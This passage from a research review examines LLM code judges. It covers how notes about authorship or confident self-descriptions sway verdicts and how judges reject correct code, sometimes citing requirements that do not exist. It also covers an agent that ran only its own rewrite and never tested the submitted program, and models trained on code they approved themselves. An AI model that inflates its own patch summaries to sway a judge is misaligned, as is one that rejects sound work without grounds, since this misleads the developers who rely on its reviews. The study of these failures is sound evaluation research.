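| No note | 58% | 59% | 62% |
| Comes from the judge's own model family | 59% | 61% | 58% |
| Comes from a well-known model | 64% | 65% | 62% |
| Follows an expert handbook | 77% | 78% | 81% |
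| Is a refined revision of the other candidate | 85% | 84% | 87% |
| Has a confident tone | 92% | 90% | 88% |
| Is long and highly detailed | 29% | 45% | 25% |

The own-family note changed the judge's choices by less than four points, while other notes changed them by more than 30 points. For test generation, the own-family note made the judge less likely to choose the candidate.

This judge was easy to sway because it could barely tell correct code from wrong code. Without a note, it was right on only 50% to 58% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Qwen3-4B, a general model, was more accurate, and no note changed its choices by more than about 13 points. But a general Qwen configuration gave a verdict in the required format only about 44% of the time, so these figures may not represent all the pairs.

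Zhao and colleagues also report results for GPT, but for all 33 combinations of note and task, the change in GPT's overall accuracy matches Qwen3-4B's to two decimal places. Two models tested separately would practically never match that closely, so the GPT figures shouldn't count as evidence until someone explains the match.

An agent's summary of its own patch can have the same effect as one of these notes, for example if it describes a careful revision that handles every edge case. It is therefore safer to remove such claims before asking a prompted judge for a verdict, and to show each pair in both orders.

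### Swapping Claude and GPT-5

*CodeAlignBench* (Mehralian, Shar and colleagues, 2025) involves real authorship rather than labels. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether its own code and code from other models followed a developer's instruction, such as avoiding recursion, not whether the code was correct. To check for favouritism, the researchers repeated part of the evaluation with GPT-5 as the judge. The table shows Claude's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro under each judge, in percentage points.

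| Task | GPT-5 as judge | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript, instruction given after a first draft | +2.1 | +1.7 |
| JavaScript, instruction given at the start | +1.3 | +8.6 |
| Java, instruction given after a first draft | +1.7 | 0.0 |
| Java, instruction given at the start | +1.7 | −1.7 |

Claude gave its own code a larger lead than GPT-5 gave Claude's code in only one of the four cases. That difference could be due to chance, since these models' scores have margins of error of roughly five to ten points. The comparison includes no code by GPT-5, so it can't show whether GPT-5 favours its own.

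### Judges that reject correct code

A judge can also be too strict with everyone's code. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether short Python programs, each in a correct and a buggy version, met their written requirements. GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct programs in one collection when it only had to answer yes or no, 59% when it also had to explain a rejection, and 73% when it had to supply a fix as well. As these demands were added, it almost entirely stopped accepting buggy programs.

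The five models gave reasons for 4,190 of these false rejections. In 48% of them, the stated reason was that the logic was wrong, often without an example input that would show the fault. In another 14%, the reason was a requirement that the task didn't contain.

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, November 2026) repeated the experiment with six newer models and found that many of the labels were wrong. For one collection, the original software defined the tests but never ran them, so any program that loaded passed. That collection's 533 pairs covered only 91 different exercises. In one exercise, the program must return the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. The program labelled correct returns 6 for an input of 7, but 6! is 720, which isn't divisible by 7. The benchmark counts a false rejection when a judge correctly rejects this program.

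| Judges and labels | Correct programs rejected, verdict only | Correct programs rejected, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Six newer models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Six newer models, audited labels, Java added | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Six newer models, after further checks of disputed programs | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The largest drop, between the first two rows, comes from the newer models or from other changes in the setup, such as the sampling settings. Most of the remaining drop comes from better labels. The figure in the last row may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for faults mainly in programs that a judge had rejected. With the final labels, the judges accepted about 1% of buggy programs under either prompt.

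Asking a judge for an explanation and a fix still leads to more false rejections, but it also gives the developer something to check. When a judge correctly rejected a buggy program, its fix passed the tests 93% of the time. When it rejected a program with no known fault, 29% of its fixes failed the tests or didn't run. An agent that automatically applies a judge's fixes would therefore break some correct code.

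Stronger models made fewer of these mistakes. With the longer prompt and audited labels, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of correct programs and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%. Letting a model run code didn't solve the problem. A coding agent using GPT-6.2 Astra accepted no buggy programs but rejected 26 of 143 correct ones, some of which may have had undiscovered faults. The agent ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, but in 168 of those it ran only its own rewrite of the program, so it didn't check whether the submitted program had the fault it claimed to have found.

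The differences between models can be much wider. Farrag cites RTLReview-Bench, a 2026 benchmark of correct and buggy modules in Verilog, a hardware design language. The share of correct modules rejected ranged from 2% to 59% across twelve current models, and all but one of the models missed at most 3.5% of the buggy modules.

On repository patches, prompted judges tend to make the opposite mistake and accept wrong code. In He and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected fewer than half of the wrong patches. A short program contains everything the judge needs, and a planted bug is often easy to spot, but the evidence against a plausible patch may be in another file. A judge's error rates on short exercises are therefore a poor guide to its error rates on patches.

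### Training on code the model has approved

Even a small bias could matter if a model's verdicts select its own training data, because each round would build on the last. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, tested this with four open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs for a fixed set of prompts, a rule selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on the selection. They compared three kinds of rule:

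- No selection keeps everything the model writes.
- An outside check keeps code that compiles, or code that is long enough and not too repetitive.
- A self-check has the model score 20,000 of its own programs and keeps the top quarter. The score is either how predictable the model finds the code or how strongly it leans toward the word "good" over "bad".

The table gives the share of programs that passed the tests of HumanEval+, a set of Python exercises. For each kind of check, it shows the version with the highest final share.

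| Model | Before training | No selection | Outside check | Self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model got much worse under every rule. The self-check worked best for three of the four models, so self-approval was not the main cause of the decline. But on MBPP+, three of the four models did worse with the same self-checks than with no selection.

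Song and colleagues conclude that stable training requires outside verification. Their experiment supports this only partly, because the outside checks didn't stop the decline either. Those checks were weak, since a program can compile and still be wrong. None of the main comparisons selected programs by testing whether they gave the right answers. The models are also small and old, and the main results appear to come from one run per condition.

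In the last round for Qwen2.5-Coder, the self-check, which relies on the model's own approval, did not favour working code. Of the programs it selected, 32.0% ran successfully, compared with 33.4% without selection and 89.8% with the compile check. In the clearest reported case of this weakness, a model's approval scores rose while its test results fell.

They also prove a theorem about when self-approval stops working. For a given task, selection changes the mix of programs as follows:

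q(c) = p(c) × r(c) / Z

Here p(c) is program c's share of the model's output, r(c) is the chance that the judge accepts c, Z is the average chance of acceptance, and q(c) is c's share of the selected code. As with generated tests, selection raises the share of correct programs only if the judge accepts them more often than wrong ones.

The theorem assumes that the same model writes and judges the code, and that on any given task it accepts every program it is likely to write with the same probability. Then r(c) equals Z, the two cancel, and training continues as if there were no selection. This result follows almost directly from the assumptions. The theorem doesn't show that repeated training leads a model to that point, or that self-approval is ever worse than no selection.

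### Verifiers trained on test results

A verifier trained on test results should have less self-preference than a prompted judge, because its training penalizes it for approving wrong code, whoever wrote it. SWE-RM's mix of attempts from several models may help too. But nobody appears to have checked. Jain and colleagues, for instance, built both their agent and their learned verifier from Qwen models. To test for self-preference in such a pair, researchers could collect wrong patches for the same issues from Qwen and from other models, and see whether the verifier scores Qwen's patches higher.

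The effect of asking for an explanation and a fix applies only to prompted judges, since a YES/NO verifier just outputs a score. The notes about authorship or quality are also specific to prompted judges, although a learned verifier that reads the agent's account of its work may respond to similar claims. Wrong labels are a problem for both kinds of judge, since researchers use test results to train and score learned verifiers.

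The theorem's central point also applies here, because the cancellation doesn't require the writer and the judge to be the same model. Any verifier that scores all of an agent's attempts alike can't select among them.

A further result by Song and colleagues describes when a learned verifier can stand in for an outside check such as tests. It implies this limit:

Share of the selected code that differs ≤ ε / z

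Here ε is the largest gap, for any program, between the verifier's chance of accepting it and the outside check's. The outside check accepts at least a share z of the model's output on every task, and the result requires ε to be smaller than z. If ε is 0.05 and the outside check accepts at least half of the attempts at every task, at most 10% of the selected code differs. If it accepts only a tenth of the attempts at some tasks, up to half of the selected code could differ.

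ε can be large even when the calibration error is low, because calibration error is an average and ε depends on the single worst case. The limit is also loosest on hard issues, where few attempts pass the tests.
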